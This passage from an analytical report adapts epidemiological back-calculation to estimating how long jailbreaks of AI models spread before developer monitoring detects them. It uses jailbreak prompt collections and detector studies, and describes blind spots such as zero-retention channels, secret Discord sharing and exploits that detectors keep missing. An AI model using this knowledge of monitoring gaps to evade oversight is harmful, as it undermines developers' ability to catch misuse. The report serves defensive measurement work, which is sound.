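| Uses if p stays at 1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Uses if p is 1%, then 2%, then 4% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the first history, the jailbreak is spreading quickly and started about 46 days before the first of these weeks. In the second, it isn't spreading, and people may have been using it 1,000 times a week for half a year while the developer's monitoring was too weak to detect it. The counts cannot show which history is true, just as the AIDS counts could not show which incubation distribution was right.

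If uses grow at rate r and the detection probability p grows at rate g, detections grow at rate r + g, and the counts determine only this sum. The rate g is negative if a detector gradually loses its ability to recognise new wordings. If p halves every 30 days, for example, a jailbreak whose use doubles every seven days will appear to double about every nine days.

Detected COVID-19 cases could grow faster or slower than infections. *Lies, Gosh Darn Lies, and not enough good statistics* argues that if testing expands along with an epidemic, positive tests can grow at twice the true rate. Two estimates of the growth rate in New York State differed by roughly a factor of two, although the higher one better matched the epidemic's later course there. In the simulations of *Stochastic model for COVID-19 in slums*, detected cases grew more slowly than infections, and the gap was widest where detection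 effort was lowest.

Some statisticians have tried to estimate the share of undetected cases from the counts alone. One method calculates a minimum number of hidden cases by squaring the latest count and dividing by the previous one. For the developer's third week this gives 40² / 20, or 80 hidden uses, which would mean that the developer detects at most a third of all uses. The second week gives 20² / 10, or 40 hidden uses, and the same maximum share. *Evaluating undercounts in epidemics* shows that during exponential growth this share depends only on the growth rate. Any series that doubles each week therefore gives a third, whether the developer detects 1% of uses or 90%.

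A long series of detections helps a little in telling spread from better monitoring, because p can't exceed 100%. If p starts at 1% and doubles every week, it reaches that limit in less than seven weeks. Ten doublings of detections can't come from better monitoring alone unless p started below 0.1%. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues made a similar argument in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (2021) about European case counts, which doubled about every three days in early March 2020. Constant under-reporting would not affect that growth rate. They argued that wider testing could exaggerate it, but not for more than a few days or in so many countries at once.

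### Evidence from outside the counts

The most direct way for the developer to separate the two histories is to run one version of its detector over the stored requests from all three weeks. The number of matches will double each week if use was growing, and stay level if only the monitoring improved. This requires logs that go back three weeks and a detector that recognises the earlier wordings as reliably as the later ones.

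A second series of data can also help if changes in monitoring don't affect it. Pellis and colleagues compared confirmed cases in Italy with hospital and intensive care figures, which depend less on testing policy, and found similar growth rates. *Pros and cons of estimating the reproduction number*, about the 2009 influenza pandemic, mentions using the growth in hospitalised cases to adjust the growth in confirmed cases when reporting changes over time. For a jailbreak, the second series might be reports from outsiders, if their number doesn't simply follow publicity.

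Records of monitoring effort are also useful. *Course of the first month of the COVID 19 outbreak* compared confirmed infections in New York State with the number of tests. Testing expanded steadily in early March 2020, but the share of positive tests also rose, eventually to over 70%. More testing alone would not normally raise that share, since it tends to reach people who are less obviously ill. The equivalent for a developer is the share of reviewed conversations that contain the jailbreak. *Modelling COVID-19 outbreaks in USA* modelled the probability of detection as rising with daily tests per head and then levelling off. The study also used deaths to fit that relationship, so even detailed records of testing did not replace a second data series.

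Random samples avoid the problem because the developer decides how many requests to examine. *Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* points out that changes in testing policy distort the usual estimates of growth, and tests methods that use random surveillance samples instead. Jailbreaks are rare, though, so the samples must be large. If 1,000 of a developer's 10 million weekly requests use the jailbreak, reviewers would have to examine 100,000 random requests a week to expect ten uses. With samples of that size, growth would be clear by the third week, when reviewers would expect 40 uses if use had quadrupled and 10 if it had not changed.

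Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, proved that in a simple model the number of people who are infectious when an epidemic is first detected follows a geometric distribution. This distribution has only one parameter, so an analyst can't estimate the rate of spread and the rate of detection separately, even with counts from many outbreaks. A developer that counts only the active accounts on the day it discovers each jailbreak has the same problem, because fast spread with good monitoring can produce the same numbers as slow spread with poor monitoring.

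*Probabilistic Models for the (sub)Tree(s) of Life* (2016) considers a hospital that screens everybody once it has found the first carrier of a resistant bacterium. The hospital knows when each patient arrived, so it can estimate what it could not estimate from the totals alone. A developer could use the date on which each account first used the jailbreak in the same way.

### Which answers survive which errors

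The developer may want to know when the jailbreak began to spread, how many uses went undetected or how fast use grew. The same mistake affects each of these estimates differently.

| Error | Start date | Uses up to the first detection | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is constant, but ten times lower than assumed | Up to 3.3 doublings too late | Ten times too low | Unaffected |
| λ is ten times lower than assumed | Up to 3.3 doublings too late | Unaffected | Unaffected |
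| Doubling time is 14 days, not seven (p = 0.001) | 29 days too late | Unaffected | Wrong |
| Mean delay is 40 days, not 10 (seven-day doubling time) | 9 days too late | 2.5 times too low | Unaffected |
| p rises while the developer assumes it is constant | Possibly months too late | Too low if p was overestimated for the early period | Too high |

The growth rate is the most robust of the three estimates as long as monitoring stays the same, because estimating it doesn't require p, λ or the delay. But a change in monitoring distorts this estimate most directly, and the error carries over to the start date. The estimated number of uses depends heavily on p and, when detection is delayed, on the length of the delay and the growth rate. The start date is sensitive to every input, but only moderately when the jailbreak spreads fast. If a developer knows p only to within a factor of ten but is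 sure it hasn't changed, it can date the start of a jailbreak that doubles every week to within about three weeks, apart from the effects of chance, but can't tell whether people used it 100 or 1,000 times before the first detection.

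## Whether the detection delay can be measured

A developer can measure how long accounts use a jailbreak before detection only if it knows when they started, and if it knew that, it wouldn't need back-calculation. HIV researchers had the same problem with the incubation period. They solved it by finding a few hundred people whose infections they could date some other way and applying those people's delays to everyone else.

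### Infection dates from stored blood

Some patients had caught HIV from a blood transfusion on a known date. In *A model-based approach for estimating the mean incubation period*, Lui, Lawrence and colleagues (1986) note that the time from exposure to diagnosis can be firmly established for these patients, but that researchers may not have observed them for long.

A larger group came from studies of hepatitis B, which recruited 6,705 gay and bisexual men at a San Francisco clinic between 1978 and 1980 and stored samples of their blood. Once an HIV test existed, researchers could run it on the old samples and place each man's infection between his last negative sample and his first positive one. Hessol, Lifson and colleagues (1989), in *Prevalence, incidence, and progression of human immunodeficiency virus infection*, asked 359 men from the hepatitis B vaccine trials for permission to test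 their samples, and 320 agreed. The share with HIV rose from 0.3% in 1978 to 50.9% in 1988.

Rutherford, Lifson and colleagues followed 489 infected men from the same recruitment (*Course of HIV-I infection in a cohort of homosexual and bisexual men*, 1990). For 177 of them, the last negative and first positive samples were at most 24 months apart. The other 312 already had the virus when they joined, so they had no negative sample. But hardly anyone in the vaccine trials had HIV in 1978, so these men had probably not had it for long.

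By the time of the analysis, 226 of the 489 men had AIDS. Rutherford and colleagues estimated that 13% of infected men develop AIDS within five years and 51% within ten. To include the men who were still well, they used the Kaplan-Meier method, which works out the risk in each period among those still under observation. For example, if 10% fall ill in the first year and 20% of the remainder in the second, 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, are still well after two years.

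Other cohorts had wider or narrower gaps between tests. *The effect of sexual behavior on HIV-1 seroconversion* describes an American study, begun in 1984, in which men gave blood every six months. Researchers later took the midpoint between the last negative and first positive samples as the infection date, which is off by at most about three months. In the collaboration described in *An Evaluation of HIV Elite Controller Definitions*, 85% of the 25,629 patients had two tests less than three years apart. Their midpoints could be off by up to 18 months, which is tolerable when the delay is about ten years.

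*Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989) reversed back-calculation by treating the infection curve as known and estimating the incubation period. This was possible because the city had extensive information about when gay men had caught HIV. The estimated median was 9.8 years, in line with the cohort. In the three-period example from the HIV section, an analyst who knows that 10, 20 and 40 people were infected, and that doctors diagnosed 2, 9 and 21, can calculate the delay probabilities as 2/10 = 0.2, then (9 − 4)/10 = 0.5, then (21 − 8 − 10)/10 = 0.3. A developer could estimate the detection delay the same way if privacy rules let its analysts see daily totals but not individual accounts.

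### Searching the logs again

A developer can use its stored logs as the equivalent of the stored blood. After discovering a jailbreak, it can search the logs for every account that used the exploit, note when each account first used it, and check whether routine monitoring had flagged the account before the discovery. It should leave out later flags because the discovery caused them.

This design follows accounts forward from their first use. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends it over starting with the detections and looking back. The design also finds accounts that monitoring missed, which don't appear in a list of detections.

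If logs are kept for 30 days and an account flagged today has matches going back to the start of the logs, the analyst should record its detection delay as "at least 30 days". Dropping such accounts, or recording exactly 30 days, makes monitoring look faster than it is.

Researchers in Amsterdam had a similar problem with men who already had HIV when they joined a study. *Genome-Wide Association Study on the Development of Cross-Reactive Neutralizing Antibodies* reports that they assigned these men an infection date, on average 18 months before entry. They found no significant difference in how long these men and 131 men who caught HIV during the study stayed free of AIDS. A developer could assign dates to its oldest accounts and check them against newer ones in the same way, but the 18-month figure relied on knowledge of the HIV epidemic's history, and a developer would have no comparable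 history for a new jailbreak.

The content of some conversations is never logged. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller that gave dozens of life-sciences researchers access to Claude from a country where Anthropic offers no service, and used a channel with zero data retention to hide what they asked. A search of stored conversations would miss such users, who may also be the ones trying hardest to avoid detection.

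A more basic limit is that the search finds only what the developer can recognise. If it finds 100 accounts and monitoring had flagged 20 of them, monitoring caught 20% of the recognisable accounts. But if another 400 accounts used a rewording that neither the search nor the monitoring recognises, the true share is 4%, and the results would look the same. The 20% is therefore an upper limit on the true share. Hessol and colleagues at least knew that 39 men had refused the test, whereas the developer has no count of the accounts it can't recognise.

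Ecologists estimate the size of unseen animal populations by comparing two samples, and a developer might estimate the number of accounts using a jailbreak the same way. If monitoring flags 40 accounts and a separate search finds 60, with 20 accounts on both lists, monitoring caught a third of the accounts the search found. If it also caught a third of all accounts, there are 120 in total. But this estimate requires the two methods to miss accounts independently. If both depend on the exploit's wording, they will miss the same rewordings, and the estimate will be too low.

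### Jailbreaks planted on known dates

Authorised testers could use a jailbreak on the live system from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the staff who review alerts. The developer would know the date of every test use, so it could measure both the delay and the detection probability, p, and no other design gives it a complete count of the uses it missed.

A small study would be enough. Suppose testers run 60 accounts that each use the jailbreak once a day for 30 days or until detection. If p is 1%, the developer should detect about 16 accounts, enough to estimate p to within about a quarter of its value. If p is 0.1%, the developer should detect about two, with a 17% chance of detecting none. Detecting none in 1,800 uses would still suggest that p is below about 0.17%. The dating errors in the previous section came from not knowing p to within a factor of ten, so even a rough estimate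 would help.

It is harder to tell whether the results apply to real users. Testers tend to work quickly. Before the launch of Fable 5, a public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, or about 100 an hour, according to SC Media. With p at 1%, someone working at that pace would be detected after about an hour on average, while someone who uses a jailbreak once a day would be detected after 100 days. Testers also have little reason to hide, and they may pair jailbreaks with standard harmful questions that classifiers easily recognize. These differences would make detection look faster than it is for real users.

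The result also depends on which jailbreak the testers plant. Amazon researchers reported one technique in June 2026, and Anthropic says its new classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. Planting that technique now would measure how well the developer detects a jailbreak it has already studied, not how long the jailbreak went undetected before. A fairer test would use a jailbreak from a recent outside report, before the developer has trained anything on it, and send the prompts at the pace of real accounts. Red-teaming before a launch can't replace this test. Anthropic and outside organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, but in the weeks before launch there was no ordinary traffic to make an attack harder to spot.

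### What bounty reports measure

A bounty programme records when a researcher submits a jailbreak. If the researcher also says when they first made it work, the time between the two dates is a reporting lag. This lag depends on how quickly someone who wants credit or a reward writes up the finding, and someone misusing the jailbreak has no reason to write it up.

The Amazon case gives limited evidence of one such lag. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and by 12 June the US government knew of the researchers' report. If the researchers had no access before the release, the government learned of the method at most three days after they found it. It is unknown how long monitoring would have taken to notice it. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock, which will shorten the time it takes to respond to a report but not the time it takes to detect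 a jailbreak's use.

Bounty reports are more useful if the developer checks whether monitoring had flagged the researcher's account before the report. If it had flagged 5 of 20 reporters, that would be some evidence about p. But valid reports may be scarce. The 100,000 attempts before Fable 5's launch produced only two jailbreaks, both limited to particular tasks, and a private programme with 2,000 submissions produced none.

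The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as a jailbreak. For instance, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Pliny the Liberator's post about Fable 5 did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. If the developer settles such disputes after seeing the delays, it could leave out the embarrassingly long ones, even unintentionally.

### Dated cases in threat reports

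Developers also publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. News coverage gives durations for several of them:

| Case | Reported duration | Missing for a detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher planning bird flu experiments, with thousands of messages (Hindustan Times) | Several weeks | Date of the first flag |
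| Two Iranian units with 16 accounts, which claimed to have profiled or surveilled 6,388 people (The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*) | A year | When they began using Claude, and the first flag |
| More than 3,500 fraudulent accounts copying Claude's abilities, with over 151 million exchanges (Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic*) | May to July 2026 | Each account's first use and first flag |

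These durations can't substitute for the delay. Anthropic might have noticed the bird flu researcher in the first week and watched for a month, or noticed only at the end. Much of this misuse also may not have involved a jailbreak. Other developers, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, publish threat reports too, which may give both dates for some cases.

Even with both dates, published cases would be a poor sample. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. An account that monitoring catches on its first day seldom becomes notable, so published delays may be longer than usual. But undetected cases are also missing, which biases published delays toward being shorter. All but one of the cases involved models other than Fable and Mythos, so their delays would reflect the safeguards on those other models.

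A better source is a set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and investigations, and wrote a summary of each account's activity. If its records also hold the date of each account's first misuse, it could calculate a detection delay for each one. It should measure the delay to the first flag rather than the ban. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that investigation comes between the two.

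A new account doesn't always belong to a new user. In the reseller case, a classifier blocked a request in May and Anthropic banned the accounts, but Hindustan Times reports that the operator returned within days under new identities. If such an operator is caught every ten days for six months, the account data show a series of ten-day delays, even though the same people have been misusing the model the whole time.

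### Delays that have not run out

Suppose 100 accounts start using a jailbreak on the same day. Each undetected account has the same chance of being detected each day, and detection takes 60 days on average. An analyst who stops after 30 days has about 39 detections, with an average delay of about 14 days. The average is this low because the list of detected accounts omits those with longer delays, which is known as right truncation.

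Charniga and colleagues describe the standard correction. The analyst divides the probability of each observed delay by the probability of any delay short enough to be observed:

f(d) / F(T)

Here f(d) is the probability of a delay of d days, F(T) is the probability that the delay is at most T days, and T is the time from that account's first use to the end of the study. If the mean is 60 days, F(30) is 39% and F(10) is 15%. If an account started only ten days before the study ended, its detection after four days is weak evidence of fast monitoring, because the analyst could not have seen a delay longer than ten days. The analyst tries different means and keeps the one that makes the observed delays most probable.

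For an observed average of 13.8 days, the corrected mean is 60 days. But if the observed average were one day lower, the corrected mean would be 33 days, and if it were one day higher, about 300. With 39 accounts, chance typically shifts the average by 1.4 days. The correction removes the bias but leaves the answer almost undetermined. Waiting helps far more than collecting more accounts:

| Days observed | Share of accounts detected | Average observed delay | Detected accounts needed for a standard error of 10 days |
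|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39% | 14 days | About 1,750 |
| 60 | 63% | 25 days | About 450 |
| 120 | 86% | 41 days | About 130 |
| 180 | 95% | 51 days | About 70 |

If the log search finds the 61 accounts that monitoring missed, the analyst knows that their delays exceed 30 days, so the data are censored rather than truncated. The 100 accounts spent about 2,370 days undetected in total, and monitoring made 39 detections in that time, or one per 61 days. The standard error is about 10 days, whereas the same month of monitoring without the log search gave almost no information about the delay.

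This calculation assumes that monitoring would eventually catch every account. If it would never catch half of them, and took 19 days on average to catch the rest, it would also have detected about 39 by day 30. The average delay for those 39 would be 11 days instead of 14, a difference that is hard to detect with so few accounts. Tests with planted jailbreaks have the same problem if they stop after a month, so some should run much longer.

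Growth causes a related error when the analyst starts from detections and looks back, as with the 832 banned accounts. Fast growth makes the observed delays much too short, as in the previous section, and decline makes them too long. If the true mean is 60 days and use halves every 90 days, the accounts detected on any one day started about 110 days earlier on average. Charniga and colleagues advise against correcting for truncation and growth at once, because this overestimates the mean. Their preferred method, which groups cases by start date and corrects for truncation, performed poorly in simulations with very fast growth and long delays, the conditions that arise when a jailbreak spreads quickly and monitoring is slow.

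### When a date is only a range

A developer may know an account's first use of a jailbreak only to within a range, which statisticians call interval censoring. Suppose the developer stores only a sample of each account's requests. One account's sample shows no match on 1 May and a match on 11 May, and monitoring flags the account on 21 May. The detection delay was between 10 and 20 days.

The analyst doesn't have to pick a date in the range. Groeneboom (2023), in *Estimation of the incubation time distribution*, gives the probability of such an observation as

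[F(S) − F(S − E)] / E

where E is the length of the range in which the start must lie, and S is the time from the beginning of that range to detection. In the example, E is 10 and S is 20, so the formula averages the probability over every delay from 10 to 20 days. If the detection date is also a range, for instance because staff review flags once a week, a longer formula covers both.

The formula assumes that the start is equally likely on every day of the range. Groeneboom notes that the data can't determine the delay distribution without some assumption of this kind. Equal likelihood is reasonable for a short range but not for a long one during rapid growth. If new accounts double every seven days and the range is 30 days long, the start lies on average 8.5 days before the end of the range, so an analyst who used the 15-day midpoint would overestimate the delay by more than six days.

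Each account also provides less information when its delay is known only as a range. With exact delays, halving the error takes four times as many accounts. With ranges, and no assumption about the shape of the distribution, it can take eight times as many, because the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of accounts, as Groeneboom and Jongbloed (2025) explain in *Nonparametric estimation in uniform deconvolution and interval censoring*. Groeneboom shows that the error shrinks at the usual square-root rate if the analyst needs the distribution only in whole days. Whole days are precise enough for a developer, and the width of the ranges matters more. A six-month gap between blood tests hardly affected an estimate of ten years, but a two-week gap in the logs could obscure a delay of ten days.

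### What an adequate study would record

A minimal study would combine a log search with planted jailbreaks. For each account it would need the following:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| First matching request, or the range in which it must lie | Start of the delay |
| Oldest log available for the account | Shows whether the true start may be earlier |
| First flag, and whether it came from routine monitoring, a search or an outsider | End of the delay, without detections that the discovery itself caused |
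| Number of uses before the flag, and date of the last use | Separates slow monitoring from light use, and shows who stopped |
| Accounts with no flag by the end of the study | Turns truncation into censoring |
| Version of the monitoring in force | Keeps different detection rates apart |
| Whether the account was planted | Gives a known number of misses |

Measuring the detection delay would also require data on several jailbreaks. Five hundred accounts that share one exploit may all go undetected for the same reason, so they show little about how long the next exploit would go undetected. The HIV cohorts had a milder form of this problem, since estimates of the incubation period differed between groups of patients.

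Time is the hardest requirement to meet. If the mean delay is 60 days, the study should follow accounts for about six months, with the monitoring unchanged throughout. Anthropic changed the classifier on Fable 5 about three weeks after release. Planted jailbreaks can partly make up for a shorter study, because the developer can spread the uses over more accounts. About 260 accounts using a jailbreak once a day would make about 1,800 attempts in a week, enough for a rough estimate of p before the monitoring changes again. The developer would then have to estimate the delay for real accounts from a model of how often people use the jailbreak and when they stop.

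## What public records of jailbreaks show

Outsiders can't search a developer's logs, but they can see when people post jailbreaks online. Two research groups have published dated collections of such posts from 2023. A post is only indirect evidence that people used a jailbreak, and it doesn't show whether the developer detected it. But the same jailbreak often appears in several places on different dates, so an analyst can test back-calculation by subtracting a typical delay from a late date and comparing the result with an earlier recorded date.

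### Sorting 1,405 prompts into families

The larger collection comes from *Do Anything Now*, which extracted 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. Its 14 sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. Users of these sources had presented 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

To find versions of the same jailbreak, the researchers compared every pair of prompts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Turning "the red door" into "the red floor" takes two edits. Dividing that number by the length of the longer text and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity of 0.85. They linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which kept about 4,500 of the 986,310 possible links. They then used the Louvain algorithm to find groups with many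 more links inside them than chance would produce, and identified 131 of these families. Two prompts in a family may look quite different if a chain of intermediate versions connects them.

The number of families hardly depends on the algorithm, since three other algorithms gave 127, 130 and 140 families. The researchers chose the 0.5 threshold themselves after looking at how similar the prompts were, and this choice can affect dates. If somebody rewrites most of a jailbreak, the new version may count as a separate family, and its first recorded date will be the date of the rewrite.

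Most families of similar jailbreak prompts spread very little. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average each of these small families was shared by two accounts on two sources over 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Estimates of how long jailbreaks take to move between platforms therefore come mainly from those that spread widely.

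### A trial on the Anarchy family

Jailbreaks usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. The "Anarchy" family, whose prompts seek unethical or amoral answers, started on Discord and took much longer to spread. The website and Reddit dates below are calculated from the reported delays of 109 and 142 days.

| Anarchy family | Date in 2023 | Days since first appearance |
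|---|---|---|
| First appearance, on Discord | 3 April | 0 |
| First appearance on a website | 21 July | 109 |
| First appearance on Reddit | 23 August | 142 |
| Last appearance | 9 September | 159 |

In this trial, the website date stands in for the date of diagnosis and the Discord date for the date of infection. The jailbreak appeared on a website on 21 July, and subtracting the average delay of 23 days puts its origin at 28 June. But it was recorded on Discord on 3 April, so the estimate is 86 days too late.

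A full back-calculation uses the whole distribution of delays, but the estimate would still have been wrong. If delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 23 days, 95% of them are shorter than 69 days, so the analyst would have been 95% confident that the jailbreak appeared after 13 May. Under that distribution, fewer than one family in a hundred would take at least 109 days to reach a website.

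The trial also slightly understates the error, because Anarchy's own delay probably contributed to the average, and a fair test would exclude it. Two of the 11 largest families appeared only on the website FlowGPT. If the average covers the other nine, removing Anarchy lowers it to about 12 days and raises the error to 97 days.

*Do Anything Now* singles out Anarchy because it was unusual, so the trial shows how large the error can be rather than how large it usually is. The researchers found that Discord users had asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms, which probably explains the delay. They also found that families from Discord generally took longer to spread. An analyst could use a longer delay for those families, but somebody who finds a jailbreak on a website may not know it came from Discord.

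Anarchy also spread in an unusual order, reaching websites a month before Reddit. A developer that watched only Reddit would have missed it until the last 17 of its 159 days.

### When websites came first

Until August 2023, between 62% and 100% of each month's new jailbreak prompts came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% came from websites. The researchers attribute the shift to sites such as FlowGPT, where users began to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a service. Users then advertised these services on Reddit and Discord.

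A fixed delay of 23 days fails under these conditions. Suppose somebody first posts a jailbreak on FlowGPT on 1 October and advertises it on Reddit on 10 October. Subtracting 23 days from the website date gives 8 September, when the jailbreak may not have existed yet. This estimate is too early, although the same correction gave too late a date for Anarchy. If three quarters of new families start on websites and the rest still take 23 days to reach one, the average delay falls to about 6 days, which is wrong for both groups.

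Part of the shift may come from how the researchers collected the posts. They stopped collecting from Reddit on 30 November, so December's total includes no Reddit posts. The website JailbreakChat had already stopped updating after May, and one Discord server has prompts only from March and April.

The collection also misses delays that run past its end date, which is the right truncation described in the previous section. A family that appeared on Discord on 1 October and took as long as Anarchy to reach a website would have arrived there on 18 January 2024, after the collection ended.

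The places where people share jailbreaks have kept changing. In *PrompTrend* (2025), a later study of online communities, Discord accounted for 42.9% of first sightings. That figure isn't comparable with the 2023 shares because the two studies covered different sources. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in December that Reddit had banned a forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks, and that new terms of service at X would forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026. If users move elsewhere, delays measured on the old platforms will no longer apply.

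### First sightings and first uses

The trial treated 3 April as Anarchy's true start, but that is only the date of the earliest post the researchers found. Whoever wrote the prompt may have used it for weeks before posting it. The only firm limit on how early it could have started is the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 124 days before that post. The trial's real error is therefore at least 86 days and could be as much as 210.

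An earlier post may also exist somewhere the researchers didn't look. They found their Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT", inspecting the 20 with the most members, and keeping the six with channels for collecting prompts. They would have missed any small server that wasn't in the directory. The choice of sources also affects the dates they recorded. The earliest large family, "Basic", appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, but its variants didn't reach other forums and Discord channels until 9 February. Without that forum, the researchers would have dated the family a month later.

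Each delay is measured from the first Discord post the researchers found to the first website post they found. The measured delay is too short if they missed an earlier Discord post, and too long if they missed an earlier website post.

The same study gives a rough limit on how long OpenAI took to recognise these jailbreaks. The researchers tested 55 prompts from the 11 large families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. On average, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on the 1 March 2023 version, 67.1% on the 13 June version and 10.3% on the 6 November version. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with a blocked prompt, so the researchers suspected a new safeguard aimed at jailbreak prompts.

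If the Basic family followed this average, an effective countermeasure arrived between 156 and 302 days after the family first appeared. OpenAI may have recognised the jailbreak long before it had a countermeasure ready, so 302 days is an upper limit on the time from first post to detection and is too loose to use as a delay distribution.

### A jailbreak series built from votes

The second collection, JailbreaksOverTime, contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, where visitors voted jailbreaks up or down, and extracted 76 exploits with their vote totals. They then drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day, 3,000 in all. Half the draws imitated novices, who pick a jailbreak in proportion to its total votes, and half imitated experienced users,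 who pick in proportion to how fast it is gaining votes.

Another 900 jailbreaks are real posts from the *Do Anything Now* collection. Piet and colleagues relabelled them because many were stories written for a single purpose or lacked a harmful request. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers checked about 19,700 of these conversations and found 54 jailbreaks, or roughly one in 365. These are the only jailbreaks in their dataset that came from a log of people's requests to a model.

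The simulated jailbreaks can't be used to estimate when a jailbreak began to spread, because Piet and colleagues treat the day it gained the most votes as the day it appeared and ignore all earlier votes. If a jailbreak is posted on 1 March, gains five votes a day for 20 days, and then gains 200 on 21 March, the dataset dates it to 21 March. This rule is reasonable for testing detectors, which need a plausible mix of jailbreaks for each day, but it discards the 20 days of early spread that back-calculation is meant to recover.

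The researchers also removed 18 real posts that matched a JailbreakChat exploit but conflicted with its peak day. Their description of the removal rule contradicts itself, but they say it was meant to keep a jailbreak from appearing before its peak. The 18 posts were therefore probably early sightings, which would have been the most useful records for estimating when a jailbreak began to spread.

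If JailbreakChat really added nothing after May, then any jailbreak that first appears in the simulated data in October had already been public for at least four months. Changes later in the series would reflect the popularity of old jailbreaks rather than the arrival of new ones.

### How detection changed over nine months

Piet and colleagues trained the fixed detector from the first section only on the first month of these data. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They also tested a detector retrained every week on its own classifications, with no human labels after the first month. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the fixed one. Retraining on correct human labels did no better.

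A changing detection rate can distort estimates of growth, but a change of this size would hardly matter. If people used the jailbreak 1,000 times a day throughout, the fixed detector would catch 998 uses a day at first and 945 a day nine months later, a drop too small to be mistaken for a change in its spread.

The pooled miss rate may understate how often the detector would miss a new jailbreak. The simulated series reuses the same few dozen exploits, so the detector had already trained on many of those that appeared later. If one prompt in ten used an exploit the detector had not trained on, and all the misses were among those prompts, a pooled miss rate of 5.5% would mean that the detector missed 55% of them.

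Automatic retraining may not fix such misses, because a detector that mistakes a jailbreak for a harmless request adds that error to its next training set. Piet and colleagues saw a sign of this when they started with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector that retrained weekly on its own labels missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% missed without retraining. When retrained on correct labels, it missed 0.2%.

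### Whether a missed jailbreak is soon caught

Piet and colleagues expect their offline program, which tries a suspected exploit with other harmful requests, to catch a widely used jailbreak soon even if it misses the first use. The program missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, including those that produced nothing harmful. If each use had an independent 18.5% chance of escaping detection, only 0.6% of jailbreaks would escape three times in a row, and the expectation would be correct.

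Whether the misses are independent depends on their cause. Some happened because the user's request was only mildly harmful. The next user will probably ask for something worse, and the program will catch that. Others happened because the exploit was so long that Mistral, the small model on which the program tests exploits, produced little or no answer. The program will probably miss such an exploit every time somebody uses it, however popular it becomes.

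An average detection rate doesn't show how soon a particular jailbreak would be noticed. Piet and colleagues combined 32 jailbreaks generated by a program called AutoDAN with 50 harmful requests each, making 1,600 prompts. The weekly detector, which had not been trained on this kind of attack, flagged about 9% of them, or 144. It may have caught each jailbreak four or five times in 50 tries, in which case a real one would soon be noticed, or it may have caught three of them nearly every time and the other 29 never.

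The two detectors may tend to miss the same jailbreaks, but the evidence is weak. The offline program caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, but only 75% of those that the weekly detector had missed. The reported percentages are consistent with the weekly detector missing only seven jailbreaks, of which four produced harmful answers and the program caught three. If so, the program had a 15% chance of missing at least one of the four even if the two detectors' misses were unrelated.

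The rule that a jailbreak is used 1/p times on average before its first detection also gives too low a number when detection is uneven. Suppose the developer detects 19% of the uses of half its jailbreaks and 1% of the uses of the other half. The average detection probability is 10%, so the rule gives ten uses before the first detection. But jailbreaks in the first half are used about 5 times on average and those in the second half 100 times, which makes the overall average about 53. Piet and colleagues' simulated series contains about 40 prompts per exploit, so counting the misses separately for each exploit could show whether some are missed much more often than others.

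### Records from 2025 and 2026

The newer collections of real conversations found in a brief search are poorly suited to dating jailbreaks. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations with various models, has no timestamps or user identifiers, according to *RAW* (2026). *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled 2.2 million conversations from six collections, of which only WildChat had timestamps over a long period.

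Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a program rated both the user's text and the model's answer as toxic, whatever the user had intended. They found 36,288 of these, but the count can't date any one jailbreak because it doesn't group conversations by the exploit they used. The count can also fall even if people use jailbreaks as often as before. In WildChat, users' messages stayed about as toxic throughout, but the model's answers became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to a model update.

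The largest public version of WildChat runs from spring 2023 to July 2025 and records the time of each conversation and a scrambled form of the user's internet address. An outsider could search it for a known exploit, as a developer searches its own logs. But *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which probably removes many of the successful jailbreaks. WildChat users also agreed to have their conversations collected in return for free access, and anyone trying to hide a jailbreak would be unlikely to accept those terms.

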